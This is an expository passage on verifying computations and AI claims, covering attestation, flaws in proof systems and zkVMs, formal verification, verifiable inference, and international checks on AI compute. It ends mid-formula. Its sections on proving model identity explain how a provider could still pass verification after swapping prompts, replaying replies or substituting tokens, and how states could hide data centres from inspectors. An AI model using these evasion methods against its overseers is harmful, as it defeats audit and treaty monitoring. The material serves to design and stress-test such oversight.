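A verifier that accepts a hardware signature assumes that the manufacturer certifies only keys inside genuine chips, and that those chips keep their keys secret and measure software correctly. The reference values must also be up to date, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes, or a verifier might approve software with a known flaw.

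One company may be responsible for most of the attestation process. NVIDIA, for example, puts the keys in its GPUs, signs their firmware and runs a service that checks the evidence. Outsiders can examine only part of the design. When researchers studied it for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), only the kernel module, the software that lets the operating system control the GPU, was open source, and they had to infer how some of the other parts worked.

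Of these methods, only hardware attestation needs a manufacturer to vouch for the prover's machine. A hash-based SNARK relies on mathematics that anyone can try to break. Refereed delegation relies on at least one prover being honest, no matter which one. Stake relies on a deposit worth more to the signer than anything they would gain by lying.

Someone who extracts a chip's key can sign false evidence for any software or model, and the signatures will look the same as genuine ones. They can keep doing this until the manufacturer discovers the leak and revokes the key, or until verifiers stop accepting that type of chip. Cryptographers can estimate how hard it is to forge a signature without the key, but they have no comparable estimate of the chance that a key has already leaked.

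## Does acceptance mean the statement is true?

A customer who accepts a succinct proof relies on a soundness theorem instead of a chip maker or a deposit. Defenders of cryptographic proof consider this the strongest assurance a verifier can have. Critics seldom dispute the theorems, but object that each one covers an idealised protocol with particular settings, while the customer runs an implementation. A false statement could pass because a real hash function differs from the ideal one, the designers relied on a false conjecture, or the code has a bug. Researchers found problems of all three kinds in 2025 and 2026.

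### An attack on a standard protocol

Most non-interactive proofs use Fiat–Shamir, in which the prover derives the verifier's questions from a hash of its own messages. In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved this method secure in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a random function. But a real hash function is a short program that anyone can run. In the early 2000s, theorists used this difference to design interactive protocols that became insecure under Fiat–Shamir, but engineers ignored these results because the protocols were so artificial.

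In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a protocol that people use. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) traces their work to a draft announcement by the Ethereum Foundation. The Foundation planned to offer a bounty for attacks on Fiat–Shamir with a popular hash function, and it asked Rothblum to review the draft. He found that the Foundation's cryptographers did not know about the older, artificial attacks.

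The three researchers attacked a non-interactive version of GKR in which the prover commits to both the program and its secret input. They built a program that contains a copy of the hash function and can therefore work out the verifier's questions in advance. For a specially chosen input, the verifier accepts an output that the program did not produce. The attack works with any hash function. An attacker can also embed the malicious part in a useful program without changing any of its real outputs, so running the program on test inputs would not expose it.

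The attack requires the verifier to accept a program that the attacker wrote or altered, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security, 2025), calls the conditions "highly contrived" and does not expect practical attacks to follow. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that people are unlikely to choose such a program, because others would be more efficient, and that implementation bugs worry him more in the near term. Ran Canetti considers the attack serious. He notes that programmers often modify code to run on other systems, and that an attacker could slip something into code that is too complex to audit. Eylon Yogev believes a thief could use the attack to steal money.

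Polyhedra, a company that offers a version of the protocol, quickly released a patch that the researchers had suggested. Yogev and Gal Arnon proposed another a month later. Both patches require the program to be simpler than the hash function, so that the program cannot contain a copy of the function. Rothblum warns that stopping this attack does not rule out others.

Nested proofs, such as the single proof of a ledger's whole history, are an awkward case for any such rule, because checking the previous proof means computing the hash function. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out on his blog, A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, that the random oracle model cannot describe this arrangement, because a truly random function has no short description that fits inside a program. The usual security theorems therefore do not apply to nested proofs. Engineers use them anyway, and nobody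 has published a forgery against a program deployed for ordinary reasons.

### How many bits?

Cryptographers measure the difficulty of forging a proof in bits. At 100 bits, a cheating prover needs about 2^100 attempts on average, and each bit lost halves that number. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025), George Kadianakis of the Ethereum Foundation warns that a system advertised at 100 bits "might actually be 80". The difference is a factor of 2^20, or about a million. For scale, all of Bitcoin's miners together compute roughly 10^21 hashes per second. At that rate, 2^80 attempts would take about 20 minutes and 2^100 about 40 years. (Miners' machines could not carry out such an attack, and an attempt usually takes more than one hash.)

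The uncertainty comes from the low-degree test in hash-based SNARKs. The rate ρ is the length of the prover's data divided by the length of its polynomial encoding, so at ρ = 1/2 the encoding is twice as long as the data. The verifier has to reject any table that differs from every valid encoding in more than a fraction δ of its entries. As with sampling in replay, k random checks all miss such a table's errors with probability at most (1 − δ)^k, so a larger δ means fewer checks and a shorter proof. But to save work, the verifier tests a random combination of many tables instead of each one separately. It needs a guarantee that the combination will almost always be far from a valid encoding if any of the tables is. Mathematicians have proved such a guarantee, known as a proximity gap, for δ up to about 1 − √ρ. Many designers assumed that it also held almost up to 1 − ρ, the largest value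 that makes sense. For ρ = 1/2, the choice of δ has these effects:

| δ | Is the guarantee known to hold? | Bits per check | Checks needed for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | Yes | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.43 | Unknown | 0.8 | 125 |
| Almost 0.50 | No, disproved close to the limit | Almost 1 | Just over 100 |

According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, six papers on the subject appeared within a week in November 2025, and three of them disproved the conjecture for values of δ close to the limit. One of them, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025), refuted three versions of the assumption that support widely used proof systems and proposed weaker versions to replace them. It also showed that proving the weaker versions with a small enough error would yield new results on list decoding, an old problem about recovering messages from noisy data, so a proof may be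 a long way off.

Designers can respond to the new results in two ways. They can move δ just outside the disproved range, which zkSecurity calculates would make proofs at most 2 to 3 per cent longer, but they would still be relying on a conjecture. Or they can move δ into the proven range, which roughly doubles the proof's length and the verifier's time. The prover's time hardly changes in either case.

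These figures also help to interpret Kadianakis's warning. The disproved range alone reduces security by only two or three bits in a hundred. A loss of 20 bits would require the conjecture to fail at a much lower δ, around 0.43 in the example, and nobody knows whether it does. Yet a system that makes 100 checks at this rate has only about 50 bits of provable security, however many are advertised.

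How much this matters depends on what someone could gain from a forgery. An attacker might not find it worthwhile to make 2^80 attempts to fake one AI reply. On a ledger, one forged proof could create coins from nothing or rewrite every balance, and Ethereum holds hundreds of billions of dollars. Kadianakis therefore wants security that rests on proven bounds. He set three deadlines in 2026 for teams building systems to prove Ethereum's blocks:

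| Deadline | Provable security | Maximum proof size | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February | No minimum | No limit | Measure security with a common tool, soundcalc |
| End of May | 100 bits | 600 KiB | Describe how proofs are nested and sketch why this is sound |
| End of December | 128 bits | 300 KiB | Give a formal argument that the nesting is sound |

The last deadline is hard to meet because more security usually means a longer proof, and the teams must add 28 bits of security while the limit on proof size is halved. Kadianakis expects newer commitment schemes to make this feasible. The December deadline has not yet passed, and it is unclear how many teams met the one in May. The teams had already cut the time to prove a block from 16 minutes to 16 seconds in under a year, partly by using settings whose security nobody had proved.

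### The missing equation in Zcash

Zcash is a ledger that can hide payments. Its private pool Orchard, which opened in May 2022, uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a payment follows the rules without revealing the amount or the parties. Each proof shows that the prover knows secret values that satisfy a list of equations, called a circuit. On May 29, 2026, the security researcher Taylor Hornby discovered that Orchard's circuit was missing one necessary equation.

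A sound proof system can accept a false statement if the circuit is missing a constraint. Suppose a circuit is meant to check that a prover multiplied 5 by 3 by adding 5 three times. Its equations require the prover to add the same number each time, but they don't require that number to be 5. A prover can therefore add 7 three times, get 21, and satisfy every equation. The proof system's soundness theorem still holds, because the prover does know values that satisfy the equations. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem, since an honest prover always adds 5.

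Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash, had hired Hornby in April to look for flaws of this kind. He found this one with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, a day after Anthropic released the model. On a private test network, he used the flaw to create unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins, as Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*.

The Zcash Foundation, which develops software for the network, described the danger more narrowly. According to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply*, it said an attacker could have spent the same coins twice within Orchard but could not have inflated the total supply. The two descriptions are compatible because Zcash publicly counts the coins that enter and leave each pool. Suppose honest users put 100 coins into Orchard and a forger creates 50 more inside it. The pool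 will never pay out more than 100, so the total supply stays correct, but if the forger withdraws 50 first, the honest users can recover only 50.

*Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, an account by ZODL, the company that led the repair, describes a two-stage fix. An immediate patch would have shown anyone who read the code where the flaw was. Miners therefore first adopted a rule that blocked all Orchard transactions, and the network replaced the circuit about a day later, on June 3.

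Privacy makes it hard to tell whether anyone used the flaw during the preceding four years. On a public ledger, anyone can add up the balances to check for counterfeit coins. Orchard hides the amounts, and a counterfeit payment would have carried a proof that passed verification. ZODL found no sign of misuse. Wilcox and colleagues think misuse is unlikely because expert cryptographers had examined the circuit for years without noticing the gap, but they say users should not have to rely on the flaw being hard to find. In *Zcash Bug Could Have Let Attackers Print Cryptocurrency Out of Thin Air*, Torpey (2026) quotes Peter Todd, a longtime blockchain researcher, who argued that Zcash's privacy makes this type of flaw "far more dangerous" than it would be on Bitcoin. Torpey also notes that Zcash had a similar flaw in 2018.

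Wilcox and colleagues proposed moving everyone's coins to a new pool and counting them as they leave Orchard. If owners tried to withdraw more coins than had ever entered Orchard, the excess would show that some were counterfeit. The count could not show which ones, and if some owners never moved their real coins, the same number of counterfeits could leave undetected. The new pool, Ironwood, uses a formally verified version of the Orchard circuit, according to the Zcash Protocol Developers (2026).

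### Flaws in OpenVM and SP1

Instead of writing circuits, many developers use a zkVM, which can prove the execution of an ordinary program. Fewer circuits can then contain mistakes, but many applications depend on the same zkVM code.

*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) describes a critical flaw in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. The library handles pairings, which programs use to check certain signatures and proofs. A dishonest prover could make any false pairing equation pass, so a program that used the library to check signatures could have accepted forged ones. OpenVM's proving system was sound, and programs that did not use the library were unaffected. An AI auditor called zkao found the flaw, and version 1.6.0 fixes it. As far as Chaliasos and Pham know, every partner that builds on OpenVM has upgraded.

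SP1, another zkVM, had a flaw in its Rust verifier. Separate stages of the verifier could work from inconsistent data, so it could approve a proof of an invalid computation. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that Vitalis Salis found the flaw through a bounty programme and that Succinct, SP1's developer, published an advisory on October 11. The flaw affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 when users passed certain kinds of proof directly to that verifier. Succinct had identified one affected deployment, its own network for buying proofs from outside provers, and updated it. SP1's two most compact types of proof have separate verifiers, which did not have the flaw.

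These cases support Thaler's view that implementation bugs are the more immediate danger, since none involved a weakness in a hash function or a false conjecture. They also show that a security level in bits describes only part of a system's security, because a prover that exploits a missing equation succeeds on the first attempt.

### Comparing implementations

Developers can look for bugs by running the same program on several systems and investigating any disagreement, which is called differential testing. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes a tool that does this for zkVMs and compares their results with those of a trusted simulator of the processor they imitate. The tool has found seven new bugs in SP1, OpenVM and another zkVM, Pico.

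None of the seven bugs led a verifier to accept a false statement. Three were failures of completeness, in which the system could not prove a valid run. On this type of processor, for example, one register always holds zero, and a program can discard a result by writing it there. Two of the zkVMs could not prove a program that added 7 and 3 and discarded the answer this way. If Ethereum required a proof for every block, a bug like this could halt the network, and an attacker could trigger it with a single valid transaction. The other four bugs made a zkVM execute a program incorrectly, but its prover or verifier then rejected the run.

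Comparing honest runs cannot reveal a gap like the one in Zcash, because honest provers use the right values. zkvmBlast therefore also imitates dishonest provers by changing one value during a run and checking whether an unmodified verifier accepts the result. This reproduced a known soundness flaw in an old version of the RISC0 zkVM. The technique has to be adapted to each prover, and Chaliasos and colleagues have so far tried it on only three. It also tests only the alterations the researchers chose, so a clean result, unlike a soundness theorem, does not cover every possible prover.

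A customer can also require several independently written verifiers to accept a proof. This would protect against a mistake like the one in SP1, as long as the verifiers did not share it. It would not have helped with Zcash, whose nodes run two different programs, zcashd and zebrad. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* lists both as affected, because both used the same library for the circuit.

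### Proving the code correct

The most ambitious reply to the critics is to prove that the code is correct. Developers write the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Unlike a test, such a proof covers all possible inputs. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, August 2026) announced Lean proofs that two of OpenVM's circuits for hash functions omit no necessary equation. This rules out the kind of gap that Zcash had, but only in those two circuits.

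The value of a Lean proof depends on what it establishes. In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had verified the core of SP1, covering 62 processor instructions. Gunton (2026) examines these proofs for the Ethereum Foundation in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*. For each instruction, the proofs show that a step is correct if the equations hold for it. They do not cover the links between parts of the circuit, the consistency of memory from one step to the next, or certain lookup tables.

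The theorems also hold only under certain conditions. The theorem for a jump instruction assumed that the address was a multiple of four before an adjustment that the processor's specification requires. SP1 omitted the adjustment, so it could not prove some valid jumps. A standard test exposed the bug, although every line of the Lean proof was correct. Compilers almost never produce such jumps, so the practical effect may have been small. The Lean proofs also did not cover the October 2026 flaw, because they concerned the equations for instructions and not the program that verifies SP1's proofs.

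After Orchard was repaired, two consultants spent a week reviewing its code and produced a Lean proof that the whole circuit is sound and complete. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) reports high confidence in the result but notes that the consultants translated the circuit into Lean by hand, with help from AI. Nothing guarantees that the translation matches the deployed code, so they could have verified a slightly different circuit.

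The audit includes an example of how this can hide a flaw. One component of the library gives an unreliable result when it hashes an empty message. The AI-written translation allowed only messages with at least one part, which made the component provable but excluded the case with the flaw. Orchard never hashes an empty message, so it was not at risk, but other users of the component might be. zkSecurity is now working on a version that a program can check against the original circuit.

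oxarbitrage, in *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, shows how wide the gap between a model and the code can be. One of its Lean theorems establishes that Orchard's method of multiplying points on a curve gives the right answer. This is the same operation for which the deployed circuit lacked an equation. The theorem is correct, but it concerns the method, and the missing equation was a fault in how the circuit enforced the method. The project also assumes parts of the proof system's soundness as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

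The closest equivalent for the AI company's claim is FlashProve. Its developers used Lean to prove the protocol complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. That verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a faster C++ version. Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof. This is good evidence for the C++ version but weaker than a proof of correctness, since a flaw might appear only with an untested malicious proof. A customer with a lot at stake could also run the slow verifier.

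The developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to check this by reading the Lean statements and comparing them, and the developers supply a visual tool to help. The prover has no machine-checked proof. A bug there could make honest proofs fail or leak information about the weights, but could not make a correct verifier accept a false statement.

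Zcash developers say that AI has reduced formal verification from years to weeks, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026). Hornby's discovery suggests that attackers with similar tools may also find flaws quickly in unverified code.

### What would settle the dispute

The dispute over parameters is the easiest to settle, because designers can stop relying on conjectures about proximity gaps. Their proofs would be about twice as long, but the critics would have no objection left on this point. If the teams meet the Ethereum Foundation's December target, they will have shown that this is practical even for a large ledger.

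A forgery against a program deployed for ordinary reasons would prove the critics of Fiat–Shamir right. Its defenders would need to prove it sound with a specific, real hash function. Schneier thinks the 2025 attack has made a general proof impossible, so the proof would have to be limited to certain kinds of programs. It would be most useful if it covered nested proofs. Until someone finds such a proof, a verifier can reduce the risk by choosing the program or by accepting only programs that independent reviewers have read line by line.

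The dispute over code depends on whether the verified parts withstand attack. A fair test would require a mechanical link between the deployed code and the Lean version, theorem statements that people have reviewed, and a large bounty for forged proofs. Finding a soundness flaw in the verified part would then be strong evidence for the critics, while finding flaws only outside it for several years would favour the defenders. The two SP1 bugs fit the defenders' prediction, but two cases are too few to settle the dispute, and one of the bugs could have allowed a verifier to accept a false statement. The Ethereum Foundation aims to have zkVMs without bugs by 2027, which would require proofs of the parts left out so far, including the verifiers.

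## Is the proved statement the claim that matters?

Even if developers remove every bug and the verifier never accepts a false statement, a true statement can mislead a customer because it may be weaker than the claim it stands for. Supporters of verification think careful design can close most of this gap. Critics reply that some of the most important claims concern things no proof can cover, such as an undeclared data centre.

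### Which earlier state?

*Optional execution proofs*, an overview of a proposal to let Ethereum nodes check proofs instead of running transactions, starts with a statement that is too weak. The prover shows that it knows an earlier state and a block of transactions that together produce the new state. The statement doesn't specify which earlier state or block, so an operator could invent a state in which it owns a million coins, apply some transactions to it and prove the result. The proof would be valid even though the invented state was never part of the ledger.

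The verifier could ask for the whole earlier state, but that fills hundreds of gigabytes. The proposal uses two hashes instead. Each block contains the hash of the block before it, called its parent, and the program that the prover runs makes three checks:

1. The parent header supplied by the prover has the hash that the block gives for its parent.
2. The block is the one with the stated block hash.
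3. Running the block's transactions on records from the parent's state produces the state root in the block.

The parent hash and the block hash are public, so the verifier can compare them with hashes it already trusts. A node that has accepted the parent can then accept the next block. A new node still needs a first hash it can trust, for example one signed by validators.

### Old answers and missing data

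A proof about last week's balances remains valid this week. A nonce, a fresh random number like the one used in hardware attestation, prevents the operator from reusing the old proof. But the operator can still make a new proof about an old root.

To check freshness, the customer needs a recent root from a source it trusts. It can also keep the last root it accepted and reject any history that doesn't extend it. Even then, an operator could show two customers different histories, each valid on its own, and they would notice only if they compared roots.

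A correct and current root is of little use if the operator withholds the data behind it. Allen and colleagues therefore treat integrity (nobody has tampered with a computation) and availability as separate properties. Suppose an operator publishes a correct root with a valid proof but keeps the new balances to itself. A customer who wants to withdraw 500 coins needs a Merkle branch, and only the operator has the hashes for it. The operator could demand a ransom, and nobody else could take over and process the next block. Withholding data is worse in an optimistic scheme, because nobody else can rerun the transactions and challenge a false root.

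Light clients need to check that an operator has published the data without downloading all of it themselves. If a single record were missing, sampling the original records would probably not reveal it, so the operator first extends the data with a polynomial code, much as a probabilistically checkable proof encodes a computation. Suppose 1,000 pieces become 2,000, and any 1,000 of those are enough to reconstruct everything. To hide even one record, the operator must now withhold at least 1,001 pieces. A client that requests 30 random pieces then has less than a 2^−30 chance, or about one in a billion, of receiving them all.

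This method, data availability sampling, also requires evidence that the operator encoded the data correctly. And it needs many clients, because an operator that recognised one of them could answer its 30 requests and ignore everyone else's. Ethereum adopted a version of the method in December 2025.

AI companies' records raise a similar problem. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing all the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre, so that an auditor can later ask for the data behind any hash. The company has to store that data for as long as the agreement requires. An auditor would need to count missing data as a failed check, because otherwise a company could delete incriminating data.

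### The model that passed the test

Take the claim "this reply came from the model that passed the safety test". A proof about the weights alone covers only part of it:

| What the statement must specify | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Weights | A different model writes the reply. |
| Hidden prompt | The tested weights follow instructions that the testers never saw. |
| Sampling rule | The company picks unlikely words, or generates many replies and sends the one it prefers. |
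| Time | The company resends an old reply or relies on an outdated test result. |
| Tested version | The customer knows which model replied but not whether anyone tested it. |

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that proving a model's version is feasible with current methods and useful for checking whether outsiders' test results still apply. For AI agents, Sun and colleagues would require that the complete deployed configuration match the tested one and that the test result be valid only for a limited period.

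*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that covers much of the table. The provider publishes an identifier that commits it to the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. Each proof ties a reply to that identifier and to a nonce chosen by the customer. In a longer conversation, each reply also carries a hash that links it to the previous turns. Customers can detect a provider that goes back to an earlier point in the conversation only if they keep the latest hash.

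The identifier contains no safety test, so a tester has to run the test on the same configuration and sign a result that names the identifier. A new hidden prompt changes the identifier even if the weights stay the same. The certificate published with the new identifier has the same format and size whether the company changed its model or only its prompt, so customers can't tell from it which happened. The testers must repeat the test or decide that the old result still applies.

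The customer's software must also use the evidence. Sun and colleagues found workflows in which the step that released the payment ignored a valid check. A proof of the model's identity gives no protection if the program that receives it never compares the identifier in the proof with the one on the test result.

### A guarantee with a stated gap

FlashProve proves a whole-number version of a model. Song wanted to leave the provider's ordinary floating-point software unchanged, so FlashProve-Next records the run and later proves that randomly chosen parts of it are correct. The proof checks that each part's output is within a calculated rounding error. Each part starts from its own recorded inputs, so errors don't build up from one part to the next. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic and expert layers.

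The disadvantage is that the guarantee has a threshold. At the default setting, a provider could do just under half of the committed computation incorrectly on every reply, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and the verifier would still accept. Stricter settings require more samples:

| Bad share must be below | Samples per proof | Proving work compared with default |
|---|---|---|
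| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

These numbers are high for such loose thresholds because the samples are chosen by Fiat–Shamir, which lets the provider make many attempts in private. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and requires the total probability of success to stay below 2^−40. Half of that probability is reserved for other parts of the proof, so for a threshold σ the number of samples k must satisfy

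2^64 × (1 − σ)^k ≤ 2^−41.

At σ = 1/2, k is 105. The system draws k samples from each of three stages (processing the input, generating the reply and choosing tokens), for a total of 315. By the same formula, a threshold of 1 per cent would need about 21,700 samples in total.

Song argues that the default is enough to catch common ways of saving money. For example, routing a request to a cheaper model makes nearly all the computation behind that reply wrong. Mixing the two models within a reply would save less and require the provider to keep both in memory. This argument is useful to a customer worried about overpaying but offers little to one worried about sabotage, because changing one digit in an account number affects only one or two tokens. Song says the system does not protect against such small changes.

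The overhead is also high. When an outside party supplied the random choices and Song accepted a weaker bound, 153 samples were enough. Even then, producing the proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song therefore suggests proving at most 1 per cent of replies.

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, found that when a model's architecture is public but its weights are private, a valid inference proof does not show how much computation the provider did. This matters more to a customer who pays by model size than to one who relies on test results for the same committed weights.

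### Facts from outside the computation

The age check described earlier could not show that the authority had recorded the buyer's birthdate correctly. Any proof that uses information about the physical world has this limit.

Ledgers obtain such information through oracles, services that fetch data from outside. Allen and colleagues describe a program that needs to know whether it is raining in New York. An oracle can guarantee that the answer came from a particular weather website, but not that the website is right. Several oracle servers can fetch the data independently and combine their answers, which protects against a few dishonest servers but not against an error in a source they all use, such as a faulty thermometer.

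Alice may want to prove to a lender that her bank gives her a credit score above 700, without showing the rest of her file. The bank's website encrypts the data with a key that Alice also holds, so she could forge a record that appears to come from the bank. In the DECO protocol, Alice and the oracle each hold part of the key while she downloads the record. She commits to the encrypted record before she can alter it. She then proves in zero knowledge that the score is above 700, though the lender still has to trust the bank's figure.

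An AI agent that searches the web depends on outside data too. FlashProve-Next can cover the text that a search tool returned to the model, but Song says the guarantee does not cover whether that text is true.

Some researchers hope to extend proofs further into the physical world. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes plans by a research centre, announced in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant, to bind companies' records to their sources. A supplier's AI agent could then prove a claim about its carbon footprint without revealing confidential data. Signed meter readings would prevent the supplier from changing the figures afterwards. Someone would still have to check that the meter works and that all the fuel passes through it.

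### Claims that something does not exist

An interactive proof can show that a formula has no solution, because the formula defines every case that needs checking. Nobody has a comparable list of cases for the claim that no other training run exists. A company could prove every computation on its declared chips and still train a banned model on undeclared ones.

Such claims matter most for international agreements. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo has an interest in the subject because it develops verification systems. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checks on declared and undeclared work. Inspectors must confirm that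 declared work took place as described and followed the rules. They must also establish that known data centres did nothing else and that no hidden data centres exist.

For a known data centre, inspectors can check the negative claim by estimating the total computation from power meters or other sensors, then subtracting the declared work. If the chips were busy for 1,000 hours and the declared jobs need only 900, the operator must explain the other 100.

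Cankaya and colleagues' design addresses the same claim by recording traffic. A secret training run is much less useful if nobody can get the resulting model out of the building. Their proposed device therefore hashes everything that passes through the cables. It also rewrites message headers and adjusts timing, because either could carry hidden information. Optical splitters let the company confirm that inspectors receive only hashes, so the two sides need not agree on a processor they both trust. If 0.1 per cent of all records were misreported, an auditor who checked 3,200 at random would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting it.

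The device has not been built, and it would stop the results of secret work from leaving but not stop the work itself. It also requires guards or inspections to rule out other cables and radio links. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines network taps with recomputation, in which each side reruns declared work on computers it trusts and they compare the results.

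If these checks remain inconclusive, inspectors can take the simpler course of requiring the operator to switch the chips off and then confirming that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat this as the last resort for known sites and consider those sites manageable partly because of it.

Hidden sites are harder. Of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, public information links 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. How easily inspectors could find a hidden site depends on its size, measured here in equivalents of NVIDIA's H100 chip:

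| Size | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts of heat, usually with large cooling equipment on a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test of satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it had the chips.

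Whether 10,000 H100s are enough to break an agreement depends on its limit on training computation. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They would pass the lowest limit in three days and 10^25 operations in about a month, but would need eight years to reach the highest limit. As training methods improve, the same abilities will require less computation, so negotiators would have to lower the limit and inspectors would have to find smaller sites.

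*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site. They would then have to search only for chips that existed before the agreement.

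Baker and colleagues would add protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and work by intelligence agencies. These methods can reveal an undeclared project, which a proof system cannot do, but nobody can calculate their soundness error. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. *Beyond Training* reaches a similar conclusion about checks on the use of trained models, rating none of 20 mechanisms adequate when a highly capable state runs the model.

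Even if verification succeeded completely, it would show only that everyone had followed the technical rule. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends verifying things such as training runs, safety tests and computing resources. But as Baker and colleagues point out, proving that a training run stayed below a limit does not show that the limit prevents the danger that led to the agreement.

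### What a precise statement is worth

Defenders of proofs can accept all these gaps and still argue that a precise statement helps, because it shows what remains to be trusted. If a company says only "we run the advertised model", customers don't know whether that includes the prompt or allows for occasional substitutions. A reader of Song's paper can list the remaining questions: whether the thresholds are strict enough, who tested this identifier, and whether information from outside tools is true. The reader can then take each question to someone able to answer it. Participants at the AViD workshop similarly expected useful assurance to combine several methods with different weaknesses.

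This argument convinces experts, but most customers will see only a tick beside a reply. Gong and colleagues quote a glossary from Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, that wrongly presents such proofs as confirming a model's size. A precise statement can therefore create false confidence if a company summarises it badly. The summary needs as much scrutiny as the mathematics, and an independent tester is better suited to write it than the company's marketing department.

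### Tests that could settle the dispute

The remaining disagreement about ledgers is small, and a practical test could resolve it. A tester would shut down the operator without warning, then check whether customers who kept only a recent root can recover their balances from other computers and withdraw their coins. If they can, the root was current and the data was available.

For the safety-tested model, an outside team could take control of a company's servers during a trial and try to make the verifier accept replies that didn't come from the tested configuration. The team should be free to change the prompt, replay old replies and alter single words. Repeated failures would support the defenders, while any success would reveal something the statement had left out. For claims about the physical world, researchers could compare signed records with the results of surprise inspections and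 publish how often the two differ.

Negative claims need a different kind of test. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the checks. A government could hide clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips on its own territory and give inspectors the powers they would have under a treaty. If the inspectors reliably found every cluster large enough to exceed the treaty's limit, critics would have much less reason to call such agreements unverifiable. Better proofs about declared chips would not make up for missing the larger clusters. A second measure is the number of untraced chips, which would have to fall from around a million to fewer than a banned training run requires.

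## Can a verifier check how a model will behave?

An overseer can confirm that a company serves the same model that passed a safety test and still not know how that model will behave on untested inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues list properties that a client might want to verify in a model someone else trained, including average accuracy, the correctness of particular answers, fairness, safety, and good performance when conditions change. Ideally, the client could check all of these just by querying the model, using far less data and computation than training required.

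Sceptics argue that no verifier can check whether a model will behave safely, and they cite theorems from computability, complexity theory and cryptography. Defenders accept the theorems but look for narrower guarantees that would still be useful.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints "launch". For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q with its output switched off and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word if and only if Q finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

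Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking a neural network with a fixed input size, because such a network has finitely many inputs and processes each one in a fixed number of steps. A checker could in principle try them all, but 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10^5,000 possible inputs, which is far too many to try in practice. The theorem also rules out only a checker that works for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, as the Lean proofs of zkVM circuits show, and developers can choose designs that make such proofs easier.

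Rice's theorem applies more directly to an AI agent that can write and run code with unlimited time and memory, since the model and its tools together can carry out any computation. An overseer can avoid the theorem by limiting time and memory, but there would still be far too many cases to try one by one.

### Checking every input

A clever checker might not need to try every input, but complexity theory gives reason to doubt that any method is fast for all networks. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. These units can imitate logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

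1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

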